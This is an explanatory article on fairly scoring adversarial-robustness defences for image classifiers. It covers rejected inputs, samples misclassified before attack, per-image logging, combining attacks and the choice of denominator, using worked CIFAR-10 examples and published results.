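# Scoring adversarial defences fairly: rejected inputs and samples that were already misclassified

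## Adversarial examples and defences that can reject

A classifier is a program that takes an input and gives it one label from a fixed list. An image classifier learns from pictures that people have labelled, and a good one labels most new pictures correctly. Researchers have known since about 2013 that a tiny change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a good classifier mislabel it. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. A defence is any method for keeping the labels correct despite such changes, and researchers judge it by attacking it on a set of test pictures and counting the outcomes. Some defences can decline to label an input, and every classifier mislabels some pictures even before an attack. Evaluators disagree about how to score both cases.

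The most common test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, each showing one of ten kinds of thing (aeroplanes, frogs, trucks and so on). Its test set holds 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of each kind. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. In the standard version of the test, the attacker may change every pixel at once, but may raise or lower each value by at most 8, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

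This limit is the perturbation budget, written ε, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. Here the distance is the largest change to any single value, called ℓ∞. An unmodified test picture is a clean input, and one that an attacker has changed within the budget is an attacked input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input that lies within distance ε of a natural input and that the classifier gets wrong. The budget is small so that the right answer stays the same. A frog with every colour value off by 8 is still a frog, so the evaluator can keep using the label from the dataset.

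Real attackers have no reason to respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting matches real threats poorly. They argue that it lets researchers define robustness and try to measure it, and that a model that fails under small ℓ∞ changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. However, a model that withstands small ℓ∞ changes may still fail under those attacks.

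### Three kinds of defence

Adversarial training is the oldest of the successful methods. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the model and trains it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. The result is still an ordinary classifier, which labels every input. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of defended and undefended models, Bunzel (2026) calls adversarial training the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences.

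Other defences give each input either a label or a rejection, which Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, and most later papers write as ⊥. The rejection can come from a separate detector that flags suspicious inputs, or from the classifier itself when its confidence is low. Papers also call this abstention, or detection when the defence flags the input as adversarial. *Learning to Verify* (2026) lists models with one output for the label and another for the rejection, and methods that check whether different models behave consistently with each other. According to the paper, these defences are usually judged by both the quality of their predictions and the share of inputs for which they make one.

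A defence can also leave the trained classifier as it is and act when the classifier is used. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) distinguish input purification, which alters the picture before the classifier sees it, from model adaptation, which alters the classifier's parameters or internal activations for that particular input. *TARO* (2026), a recent purifier, cleans the picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Its classifier has had no adversarial training, so any robustness must come from the cleaning. Defences of this sort are harder to score than an ordinary classifier, even though they normally output a label too, because they are much harder to attack properly. They are also slower, and the nine that Croce, Gowal and colleagues examined needed between 2 and 518 times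 the computation of the bare classifier.

### Robust accuracy

The standard measure begins from the robust error of a classifier $f$:

$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{x':\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\right]$$

Let $x$ be a clean input with true label $y$, and let $x'$ be any input whose distance $d$ from $x$ is at most ε. The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}$ is 1 if the classifier's output on $x'$ differs from $y$, and 0 if it matches. The maximum is over all such $x'$, a set called the ε-ball around $x$, so the whole sample counts as an error if the term is 1 for even one $x'$. The expectation averages over samples drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which on a finite test set gives the share of samples that count as errors. Robust accuracy is one minus this error, which is the share of all test samples that the classifier labels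 correctly on every input in the ε-ball.

Under this formula, a sample that the classifier gets wrong when clean can never count as robust because, as Tramèr points out, the ball contains $x$ itself. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed clean accuracy. A rejection anywhere in the ball also counts as an error, because ⊥ is not equal to $y$. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) states this explicitly before proposing an alternative.

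Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a classifier of realistic size. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and with 17 permitted settings for most of them, the ball holds roughly 10 to the power 3,780 pictures. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper behind the leaderboard of the same name, that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So evaluators run an attack, which searches the ball for a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The search usually starts at or near the clean picture and changes it step by step, in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error, while staying inside the ball. If the search finds a misclassified picture, the sample is not robust. If it finds nothing, either no such picture exists or the search missed it. The evaluator scores the sample as robust in both cases, so an attack gives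 only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Some methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no adversarial example exists around a given picture. For one small network on RobustBench, the proof covers 32.24% of the test samples, and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between two figures only 0.4 points apart. Such a small gap is unusual, because the lower bound tends to be far too low to be useful for networks that weren't trained to make such proofs possible.

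The upper bound can also be far too high. When Croce and colleagues attacked nine test-time defences afresh on CIFAR-10, every one scored below its published figure. One purifier fell from 69.71% to 33.7%, another from 51.02% to 3.7%, and four of the nine made the underlying classifier less robust than it was without a defence. One defence's score was too high because most of the "attacked" pictures in its evaluation were clean. Its developers had run AutoAttack, a standard package, on the underlying classifier and then fed the resulting pictures to the defended model. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when its search fails or when the classifier was already wrong. On 1,000 test samples, this procedure gave the defence 60.9%. With pictures that an attack had altered, it scored 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the bare classifier.

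An attacker designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence, including any rejection rule. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation that does not attempt one as fundamentally flawed, because existing attacks were developed against earlier defences and may well fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### What real scores look like

RobustBench is the closest thing the field has to a standard benchmark. Its maintainers test each submitted model with AutoAttack, which applies four attacks in turn, and also record any outside attack that lowers the score further. In the copy of 2 April 2026, the best known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ and 8/255 is 73.71%. The model with this score is a very large adversarially trained network from 2024, with 300 million synthetic images added to its training data and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. An ordinary undefended network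 has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Bunzel calculates a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% across the 98 defended models in this category.

Two other models could rank first. MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel names it the most robust based on that score. An adaptive attack has since cut it to 73.10%, which puts it second. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), report 74.97% under AutoAttack. They measured this themselves, and the leaderboard copy does not list their model, so it is probably best to treat the figure as plausible but one that still needs an outside check. Either way, the best classifiers score in the low to mid seventies.

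These scores are all for models that must answer. Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that return a score for each class, with no option to reject (⊥). They also exclude randomised models and models that run an optimisation at inference time, arguing that no standard attack tests those reliably. A claimed 90% at this budget would be a major advance for a plain classifier, but for a defence that can reject inputs it might be either a similar advance or only the result of a different way of counting.

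### What a rejection is worth, and what to do with samples that were wrong from the start

Imagine a defence that answers ⊥ to everything. It never gives a wrong label, so no attacker can ever make it give one, and if only wrong labels count as errors it scores a perfect 100%. Under the standard formula it scores 0%. Nobody would deploy it, but the case does show that the number depends entirely on what the evaluator decides a rejection is worth. (Robust accuracy with detection, the measure in Tramèr's paper, credits rejections of attacked inputs but demands the right label on the clean one, and so excludes this defence.)

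How to score a defence that rejects only some inputs seems to depend on what happens after a rejection. Chen and colleagues consider a self-driving car whose classifier reads traffic signs. Abstaining is often much safer than acting on a wrong label. But if the classifier rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign that it could have read correctly, the car may be unable to respond properly and a person has to step in. Giving that rejection no penalty is too lenient, but penalising it as much as a misread sign ignores the reason for letting the classifier reject inputs.

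Samples that the model misclassified before any attack also complicate scoring. Carlini and colleagues mention in a footnote that papers often require the clean input to be classified correctly before they call the altered one an adversarial example, but that this varies. The distinction matters because an attack can only cause new errors on samples the model originally got right. A classifier that labels every picture "frog" gets 10% of CIFAR-10 right, and no perturbation will change any of its answers. Its robust accuracy is only 10%, but its attack success rate, computed over the samples it originally got right, is 0%, the best possible score.

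Models on the leaderboard show a milder form of the same thing. The small network with the proof is wrong on more than half of the clean pictures. Here it stands beside three other entries from RobustBench, with the losses worked out from the two accuracies:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points lost to attack | Attack success rate on samples that were right when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
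| Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 | 21.3% |
| Early adversarially trained network (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 | 49.5% |
| Small network with proof (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% | 12.09 | 27.0% |
| Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 | 100% |

The small network is the most robust of the four by points lost, ahead of the best entry on the leaderboard. It still beats the 2018 network comfortably by attack success rate, although under attack it labels only about 33% of pictures correctly, compared with about 44% for the 2018 network. A reader given only the attack success rate, without the clean accuracy, cannot tell that the small network labels fewer pictures correctly under attack.

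## Recording what happens to each test sample

An evaluator can avoid this problem by recording what happened to every test image before computing any score. A log with one row per image is enough, and anyone who has it can calculate the attack success rate, the robust accuracy and several other scores, including ones the evaluator chose not to report.

### What goes in a row

Each row starts with the image's position in the dataset and its true label. The evaluator then runs the defence on the clean input and notes one of three outcomes: correct, wrong or rejected. After the attack, the evaluator notes the outcome on the input that the attack returned, using the same three words. Two more entries are easy to forget: the label that the classifier would have given had it not rejected, and the size of the perturbation. Five invented rows for CIFAR-10 show the format, with the size in steps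 of 1/255:

| Image | True label | Clean outcome | Classifier's label, clean | Outcome after attack | Classifier's label, attacked | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | frog | correct | frog | correct | frog | 8 |
| 2 | truck | correct | truck | rejected | automobile | 8 |
| 3 | cat | correct | cat | wrong | dog | 6 |
| 4 | deer | wrong | horse | correct | deer | 8 |
| 5 | ship | rejected | ship | wrong | aeroplane | 3 |

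The defence prevented an error by rejecting the attacked truck, which its classifier would have labelled as an automobile. It also rejected the clean ship, which the classifier would have labelled correctly. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the outcome columns alone.

Defences probably also reject many attacked inputs that the underlying classifier labels correctly. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) notes that adversarially trained classifiers label more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 inputs correctly, and argues that a defence should reject the inputs it would get wrong rather than every altered input. In the design it describes, the defence rejects an input when a certainty score falls below a threshold. The underlying classifier still produces a label, and recording it takes almost no extra work. If rejection is an eleventh class instead,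 the evaluator can record the highest-scoring of the other ten.

The perturbation size helps to check the attack. A size above the budget means the attack was invalid, and a size of zero means it returned the clean image. A column of zeros would have exposed the mistake behind the test-time defence's score of 60.9%. Some scores also need the size. Chen and colleagues penalise a rejection according to the perturbation size, so their total robust loss requires the sizes for rejected inputs as well as misclassified ones.

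With the size of each distortion recorded, an evaluator can also plot attack success against budget. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, defines this curve as the share of test images that the attack fools with a distortion of at most D, and notes that many benchmarks report only one point on it. The curve is only meaningful if the attack searches for the smallest change that works. Many attacks maximise damage within a fixed budget, so the sizes they return are a poor guide to how small a change would have been enough. For those attacks, Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the budget for each image.

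### Which input the attack returns

The outcome after the attack depends on which input the evaluator tests. An attack tries many versions of an image, and its program returns one of them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that many programs return the last version even when an earlier one had already fooled the model. The fault affected a standard attack in the four most-used Python libraries of the time. If the last version doesn't fool the model, an evaluator who tests only that version will record "correct" for an image on which the attack had succeeded.

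Pintor and colleagues fix this with a wrapper that runs the attack and keeps the best version of the sample found at any step. For a defence that can reject inputs, the wrapper has to test each version against the whole defence, not only the classifier. Otherwise it may keep a version that fools the classifier but is rejected, and discard one that the defence would have accepted and misclassified.

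### Several attacks on the same image

Most evaluations run more than one attack, and the outcomes may differ for the same image. The row should then record the worst outcome, ranked from worst to best as wrong, rejected, correct. If one attack leads to a rejection and another to a wrong label, the evaluator records "wrong". An image counts as correct only if the defence labelled it correctly under every attack.

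This order works whether or not the evaluator later treats a rejection as an error. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, build their measures the same way. They count an image as wrong if it is misclassified under any attack, and as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack. The clean outcome has its own column and is not part of the comparison.

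A common shortcut is to compute a score for each attack and report the lowest. The result can be far too favourable to the defence. Let $s_{i,a}$ be 1 if the defence succeeds on image $i$ under attack $a$, and 0 if it fails. For $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a}s_{i,a}\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{i,a}$$

An evaluator can take the worst attack for each image and then average over images, or average over images for each attack and then take the worst attack. The two results are equal only if a single attack breaks every image that any of the attacks can break.

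Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls the left-hand method attack bundling and gives an example with two images. The first attack fools the model only on image 1, and the second only on image 2. Each attack produces an error rate of 50%, so the shortcut gives 50%, but an attacker who can try both will fool the model on both images. With n images and n attacks that each fool the model on a different image, the shortcut gives an error rate of 1/n when the true rate is 100%.

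The gap is usually much smaller, at least for classifiers that cannot reject inputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the strongest attack against it, but say that the strongest single attack overall often gives a very similar result. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports results for the 2018 adversarially trained network in the table above. The network's accuracy is 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% under the four attacks run separately, and 44.04% when they are combined image by image. The difference between the strongest single attack and the combination is 24 images out of 10,000.

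The gap can be much larger for defences that reject inputs. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020) trained a classifier to have low confidence on attacked images, so that it could reject them. They tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, with seven attacks and 84 restarts (repeat runs from different starting points). The strongest single run gave an error rate of 23.6% on accepted inputs, but taking the worst outcome for each image raised it to 39.1%. For a classifier with conventional adversarial training and the same option to reject, the error rate rose from 52.1% to 56.0%. The new method's lead was therefore 28.5 points when measured by the strongest single run and 16.9 points when measured image by image. This is only one dataset, but a plausible reason for the difference is that the attacker needs the classifier to give a wrong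 label with high confidence, and any one run seems to achieve this for only some of the images.

Taking the worst outcome assumes that the attacker can try everything and then use what worked. Goodfellow thinks this is reasonable when the attacker has a copy of the model, but notes that it can overstate the attacker's success against randomised defences, because an input that fooled the model once may fail the next time. He suggests choosing the input that does best on average over repeated calls.

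All the attacks must also use the same perturbation budget and distance measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several distance measures, and the worst-case score was on average 23.5 points below the score for ℓ∞ alone. An evaluator who adds attacks that use other distance measures to an ℓ∞ log no longer has a result for ℓ∞.

### The nine possible outcomes

With three outcomes before the attack and three after it, every image falls into one of nine groups. Suppose that an evaluator tests a defence on 1,000 images and gets these invented results:

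| Clean outcome | Correct after attack | Rejected after attack | Wrong after attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 450 | 200 | 200 | 850 |
| Wrong | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
| Rejected | 5 | 30 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 485 | 270 | 245 | 1,000 |

Here the defence serves as its own reference model, so "clean-correct" means the defence labelled the clean image correctly. In the second row, 30 images end up correct, which is possible because a change to an input can accidentally turn a wrong label into the right one.

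The defence rejected the clean versions of 50 images, which prevented 20 classification errors but lost 30 labels that would have been correct. Clean accuracy is 85.0% if rejections count as errors, and 89.5% among the 950 images that the defence accepted. It would have been 88.0% without the option to reject. Only the 88.0% figure requires the labels that the classifier would have given the rejected images, which are not in the table.

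### Seven scores from one log

The same nine counts give at least seven scores for performance under attack:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not fooled | (485 + 270) / 1,000 | 75.5% |
| Correct after attack | 485 / 1,000 | 48.5% |
| Correct among accepted attacked inputs | 485 / (485 + 245) | 66.4% |
| Clean-correct, then correct or rejected | (450 + 200) / 1,000 | 65.0% |
| Clean-correct and still correct | 450 / 1,000 | 45.0% |
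| Correct or rejected, among clean-correct samples | (450 + 200) / 850 | 76.5% |
| Still correct, among clean-correct samples | 450 / 850 | 52.9% |

"Not fooled" means the attack failed to make the defence output a wrong label. *GAT* (2019), which combines a classifier with a detector for each class, uses this standard, so it counts a rejected attacked input as properly handled regardless of the underlying label. The 755 successes include 105 images that the defence had mislabelled or rejected when they were clean.

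The 48.5% is the share of images labelled correctly after the attack, and a rejection counts against the defence. It includes these images regardless of their outcome before the attack, so the 30 that went from wrong to correct and the 5 that went from rejected to correct are counted.

The 66.4% measures how often the defence is correct when it gives an answer under attack. It excludes the 270 rejected inputs, so it has to appear beside the coverage, which is 73.0% here. With several attacks, the evaluator must also define "accepted". Suppose the defence labels an image correctly under one attack and rejects it under another. Addepalli and colleagues leave that image out, while Stutz and colleagues keep it in the denominator because the defence accepted at least one version. The two methods can therefore give different percentages for the same defence.

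The 65.0% is robust accuracy with detection, the measure from Tramèr, and the 45.0% is standard robust accuracy. Both are upper bounds, like any score obtained by running attacks.

The last two scores use the same successes but divide by the 850 clean-correct images. They measure how often the defence withstands an attack on an image it originally classified correctly. Subtracting them from 100% gives the attack success rate, which is 23.5% if the attacker needs a wrong label and 47.1% if forcing a rejection is also enough. The 76.5% is close to the 75.5% for "not fooled" by coincidence, as the two have different numerators and denominators.

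Two scores computed from the same log can also rank defences in opposite orders. Addepalli and colleagues ran six attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and let each defence reject up to 10% of the clean images that it would have labelled correctly. For an adversarially trained classifier, 43.99% of images stayed correct under every attack and 42.00% were wrong under at least one. For the classifier from Stutz and colleagues, the corresponding figures were 0% and 8.52%. The Stutz classifier therefore scores higher on "not fooled" (91.5% against 58.0%) but lower on "correct after attack" (0% against 44.0%).

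The 8.52% is probably too low. The same paper reports that an adaptive attack with a budget of only 3/255 got 36.5% of its adversarial examples accepted, and every input within 3/255 is also within 8/255.

Keeping only the worst outcome also hides some of the rejections. In the same experiment, the adversarially trained classifier has "rejected" as its worst outcome on 14.0% of images, but at least one attack could make it reject 44.2%. The other 30.2% are recorded as "wrong" because a different attack caused that worse outcome. The larger figure matters if the attacker wants rejections, for example to force a driver to take over from a self-driving car. An evaluator who keeps a separate row for each attack can compute both figures.

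### What to publish

The minimum record is the nine counts, the budget, the distance measure, the attacks and the rejection threshold. The row and column totals alone are not enough to recover the 65.0%. The defence got 850 clean images right and rejected 50, and after the attack it got 485 right and rejected 270. Those totals fit any value from 60.5% to 75.5%, depending on how many of the 245 wrong answers after the attack were on images the defence had got right before it. Standard robust accuracy could be anywhere from 33.5% to 48.5%.

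Publishing the whole log is better, and for the full CIFAR-10 test set it has only 10,000 rows. Other researchers can use it to count only the images that a different reference model labels correctly, compare two defences on the same images, or add the results of a new attack without rerunning the old attacks. Many detector papers have published much less than nine counts. When Tramèr chose 14 published detectors to examine, he looked for papers with usable error rates. Some papers gave only a single summary figure, from which he could not derive a useful bound on the detector's robustness.

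## Which samples belong in the denominator

Suppose an attack on 1,000 test images turns 380 correct labels into wrong ones. The evaluator can divide the 380 by all 1,000 images, or only by those the defence labelled correctly before the attack. If the defence labelled 950 clean images correctly, the attack's success rate is 38% by the first method and 40% by the second. The gap is small here because the defence makes few errors on clean images. For a less accurate defence, it can be large enough to change which of two defences looks better.

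Robust accuracy divides by all samples, and attack success rate usually divides by the clean-correct ones. For a defence that always gives a label, with clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$,

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{c-r}{c}=1-\frac{r}{c}$$

A rate of 40% fits a defence with 95% clean and 57% robust accuracy, and it also fits one with 50% and 30%.

### What papers divide by

Recent attack papers often use only the clean-correct samples as the denominator. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulate metal reflectors placed on and around military vehicles to fool a classifier of radar images. Of the images classified correctly without the reflectors, they report the share misclassified with them. They call this the fooling rate and mention that other papers call it attack success rate or error rate. Their main target classifier has a clean accuracy of 99.6%, so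 dividing by all images would lower its fooling rate of 69.1% by only about 0.3 points. The averaging probably matters more. They average the rates of ten vehicle classes equally, although the dataset has 1,415 images of one vehicle and 428 of another, so an image from the smaller class has about three times the weight of one from the larger.

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) alters the soundtrack of a video so that a model which takes sound, pictures and text answers questions about it wrongly. It also divides by the number of questions that the model answered correctly before the attack. Its strongest attack succeeds on 96.03% of these in one set of questions, but on only 13.80% in another, which covers musical performances. The lower figure is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy. A model that started at 90% would still answer 78% of all questions correctly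 after the attack, while one that started at 60% would answer only 52% correctly.

Other papers divide by all samples. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) define attack success rate as the share of all samples that the attack perturbs successfully, and say that it carries the same information as robust accuracy. That is true only if samples that were already misclassified count as successful attacks. If they don't, the score is $c-r$, and the reader needs the clean accuracy $c$ to recover the robust accuracy $r$. The definition doesn't specify whether they count, but the paper reports a 100% success rate for AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network with 87% clean accuracy. If the 13% that were already misclassified didn't count as successes, the rate couldn't exceed 87% of all samples, so either they counted or the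 evaluation left them out.

Carlini and colleagues mention another rule, which counts any change of label as an adversarial example. If a classifier labels a clean image of a deer "horse", an attack succeeds by changing the label to "frog", or even to "deer". A defence can therefore lose points when an attack corrects one of its mistakes.

Even with the same denominator, two success rates may not be comparable. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) surveys 20 attacks that work without access to the model's internals. It defines the success rate over clean-correct samples and checks which conditions each paper places on a success: a wrong label, a limit on queries to the model, and a limit on the perturbation. The 20 papers use five different combinations, and the most common one, a wrong label within a perturbation limit, appears in only nine. One attack has a reported success rate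 of 92.2% on a particular network and another has 100%, but only the first had to stay within a perturbation limit.

### Clean errors and errors that the attack adds

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f)=R_{\text{nat}}(f)+R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean samples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right when clean, but that lie close enough to the decision boundary (where the classifier's label changes) for an attacker to push them across. Zhang and colleagues prove their results for two classes first, but the split works for any number of classes because every sample counted as an error was either misclassified when clean or misclassified only after the attack,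 never both. In the log of 1,000 images with rejections counted as errors, for example, the robust error of 55% consists of 15 percentage points from clean errors and 40 from errors that the attack added.

The attack success rate is the boundary error divided by the clean accuracy:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{R_{\text{bdy}}(f)}{1-R_{\text{nat}}(f)}$$

A defence can lower its attack success rate by resisting more attacks, but the rate also depends on which clean samples it misclassifies.

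Zhang and colleagues use the split to design a training method called TRADES, which has one term for accuracy on clean inputs and another that pushes the decision boundary away from them. A parameter balances the two terms. Different settings can produce one classifier that is more accurate on clean inputs and another that loses less accuracy under attack, so the choice of denominator often matters in practice.

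### Two defences that change places

Imagine two defences, B and C, that an evaluator attacks with the same budget on the same images:

| | Defence B | Defence C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 57% | 52% |
| Clean errors | 5% | 20% |
| Errors added by the attack | 38% | 28% |
| Clean-correct samples that stay correct | 60% | 65% |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 35% |

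B leads C by 5 points over all samples but trails it by 5 points over clean-correct samples. With a clean accuracy of 80%, C would rank below B on the first measure and above it on the second at any robust accuracy between 48% and 57%.

B is the better choice for someone who needs correct labels. It labels more images correctly than C both when no images are attacked and when all of them are, so it also does better for any mixture of the two. C's lead is relevant to a narrower question, which is how likely an attacker is to spoil an answer the defence would otherwise get right. A researcher might ask this to study how stable a model's correct answers are, or to compare several attacks on one model. In the second case, the denominator is the same for every attack, so it can't change the ranking.

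C could still be the better choice if an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues accept that the impact can differ. Suppose that a clean error does 1 unit of harm and an error added by an attack does $k$ units. If every image is attacked, the harm per 100 images is $5+38k$ for B and $20+28k$ for C, so C does less harm when $k$ is above 1.5. If attackers alter only one image in ten, $k$ has to be above 15. Both calculations use the 38 and 28 points in the table, not the success rates of 40% and 35%. An attacker who can choose the image may not need to alter it, because C already mislabels 20% of clean images, compared with 5% for B.

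### The case for leaving out misclassified samples

There is a reasonable argument for counting only samples that the model classifies correctly before the attack. According to this argument, an attack on an image that the model already gets wrong succeeds by default, so including such images gives no information about the defence and may mislead the reader. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (Pestana, Liu and colleagues, 2020) attributes the argument to a 2018 paper by Akhtar, Liu and Mian.

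The argument works well for judging attacks. The small network with a robustness proof on RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 44.73%. An "attack" that returned every picture unchanged would have a success rate of 55.27% over all samples, but the correct rate of 0% over clean-correct samples.

For judging defences, the argument is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs are points on a line and the true label alternates between short stretches. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs but has an attack success rate of 0%. The ideal classifier for clean inputs is always right, but its attack success rate is 100% because every input lies close to a boundary. The example is artificial because moving a point by ε can change its true label, and evaluators choose budgets to prevent that. However, a classifier that labels every photograph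 "frog" also has an attack success rate of 0%.

A useful defence can also gain from the denominator. Of every 1,000 images, B labels 380 correctly when clean but wrongly under attack. Suppose a change in training makes B mislabel 100 of those 380 even when clean. Its clean accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, and its robust accuracy stays at 57%. But the attack now succeeds on only 280 of the 850 images that B labels correctly when clean, so the attack success rate falls from 40% to 32.9%. B now scores better than C on this measure, although it protects no more images than before.

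Developers can do this unintentionally. When a model becomes less accurate, the images it starts to misclassify are probably the difficult ones, and an attack would probably have succeeded on many of them anyway. To separate the attack's effect from the clean errors, an evaluator can report both terms of the robust error. This avoids the confusion that Akhtar and his co-authors worry about and keeps every sample in the count.

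### Right according to which model

"Clean-correct" also depends on which model classifies the clean images. Most papers use the model under attack, so each defence in a comparison is scored on a different set of images. B's 60% is measured on 950 images and C's 65% on 800, and C's images are likely to be easier on average.

Suppose B also correctly labels all 800 of the clean images that C labels correctly. On these shared images, C still scores 65%, but B could score anywhere from 52.5% to 71.3%, depending on how many of the 570 images it labels correctly under attack are among the 150 that only B gets right when clean. If fewer than 50 are, B leads on the shared images as well. Counting them requires per-image results, such as a log with one row per image, because the four published accuracies don't show which images overlap.

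The undefended model is a natural reference for defences that wrap the same classifier, such as purifiers and detectors. They then all have the same denominator, and if success requires the right label after the attack, a defence that spoils clean images scores lower. However, a defence gets no credit for images that it labels correctly and the undefended model does not. It can also get credit for chosen images that it mislabels when clean but labels correctly after the attack. For an adversarially trained network, which doesn't contain the undefended model, this choice seems fairly arbitrary.

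The evaluator can instead keep only the images that every model in the comparison labels correctly. Every model is then tested on the same images and starts from 100% accuracy, but the test set is smaller and easier, and it changes whenever somebody adds a model. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, applied this filter with seven models to the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This left only 19,025 images, about 38% of the set. The filter made sense for their study of how often an adversarial example made for one model also fools another, because a failure by the second model means little if it couldn't label the clean image either. They describe the result as a best-case analysis.

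Images that all seven models classify correctly can still differ in how hard they are to attack. When Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise to the 19,025 images or changed their contrast, without any attack, at least one model mislabelled about half of them (9,615). Attacks that started from these fragile images transferred between models far more often than those that started from the rest. Two evaluators who each draw 1,000 images from the filtered set can therefore get noticeably different results. Ozbulak and colleagues found transfer rates that differed by up to 12.5% between such random samples.

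When comparing defences, it is probably best to compute the main score on all samples and a second score on only the images that every model classifies correctly. Whichever set an evaluator chooses, the report should name it and give the number of images in it.

### Hand-picked images

A subset can favour a defence much more if its images are also hard to attack. Pestana and colleagues built one to measure the effect. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr, using keywords for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and took only recent uploads so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They kept the 434,337 that three standard classifiers all labelled correctly, then attacked each with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard step-by-step attack, using a budget of 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. Without any defence, all three classifiers still labelled only 15,554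 of the attacked images correctly.

Pestana and colleagues tested two defences on 5,000 of these robust images and on a comparison set of non-robust ones. BaRT applies a random series of image transformations before classification, and ResUpNet restores the brightness channel of the picture. At twice the budget they had used to select the images, the accuracies under PGD were:

| Classifier | Images | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
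|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Non-robust | 0% | 4.1% | 14.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Robust | 43.9% | 57.2% | 83.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | Non-robust | 0% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | Robust | 55.5% | 67.0% | 88.4% |
| VGG-16 | Non-robust | 0% | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| VGG-16 | Robust | 26.3% | 33.8% | 65.8% |

With ResNet-50, the same defence scores 14.0% on one set of images and 83.9% on the other. Its apparent benefit also grows from 14 points to 40, so reporting the undefended model's score on the same subset doesn't remove the distortion.

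Some of the results are circular. Undefended ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 score almost 100% on the robust images at the original budget of 0.01, but those images were selected by running the same attack on these two classifiers and a third. The table is better evidence because it uses a larger budget, and its VGG-16 rows are better still because VGG-16 was not used in the selection. The defences seem to have been tested on images made to fool the classifier alone, so an adaptive attack, which also targets the defence, would probably lower all the scores in the last two columns.

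Papers that hand-pick their images usually apply only the first step, keeping images that several models label correctly. Pestana and colleagues warn that this alone can mislead, and say that some papers have reported a defence accuracy near 100% on such subsets. Their tables don't separate the two steps, but the attack succeeded against at least one undefended classifier for 96.4% of the images that passed the first step, which suggests that the second step accounts for most of the difference. Keeping only clean-correct images still raises the score by a predictable amount. B goes from 57% to 60% and C from 52% to 65%, although neither defence changes.

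A reviewer can check a suspicious subset by running a fixed attack on a public undefended model. Pestana and colleagues propose measuring how easy the set is by the share of images that keep their label under the attack. With PGD at 0.01, that share was between 0.03 and 0.08 on their non-robust sets and above 0.5 on their robust ones. If an undefended model does surprisingly well under a strong attack, that suggests the images are unusual.

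### How large a difference has to be

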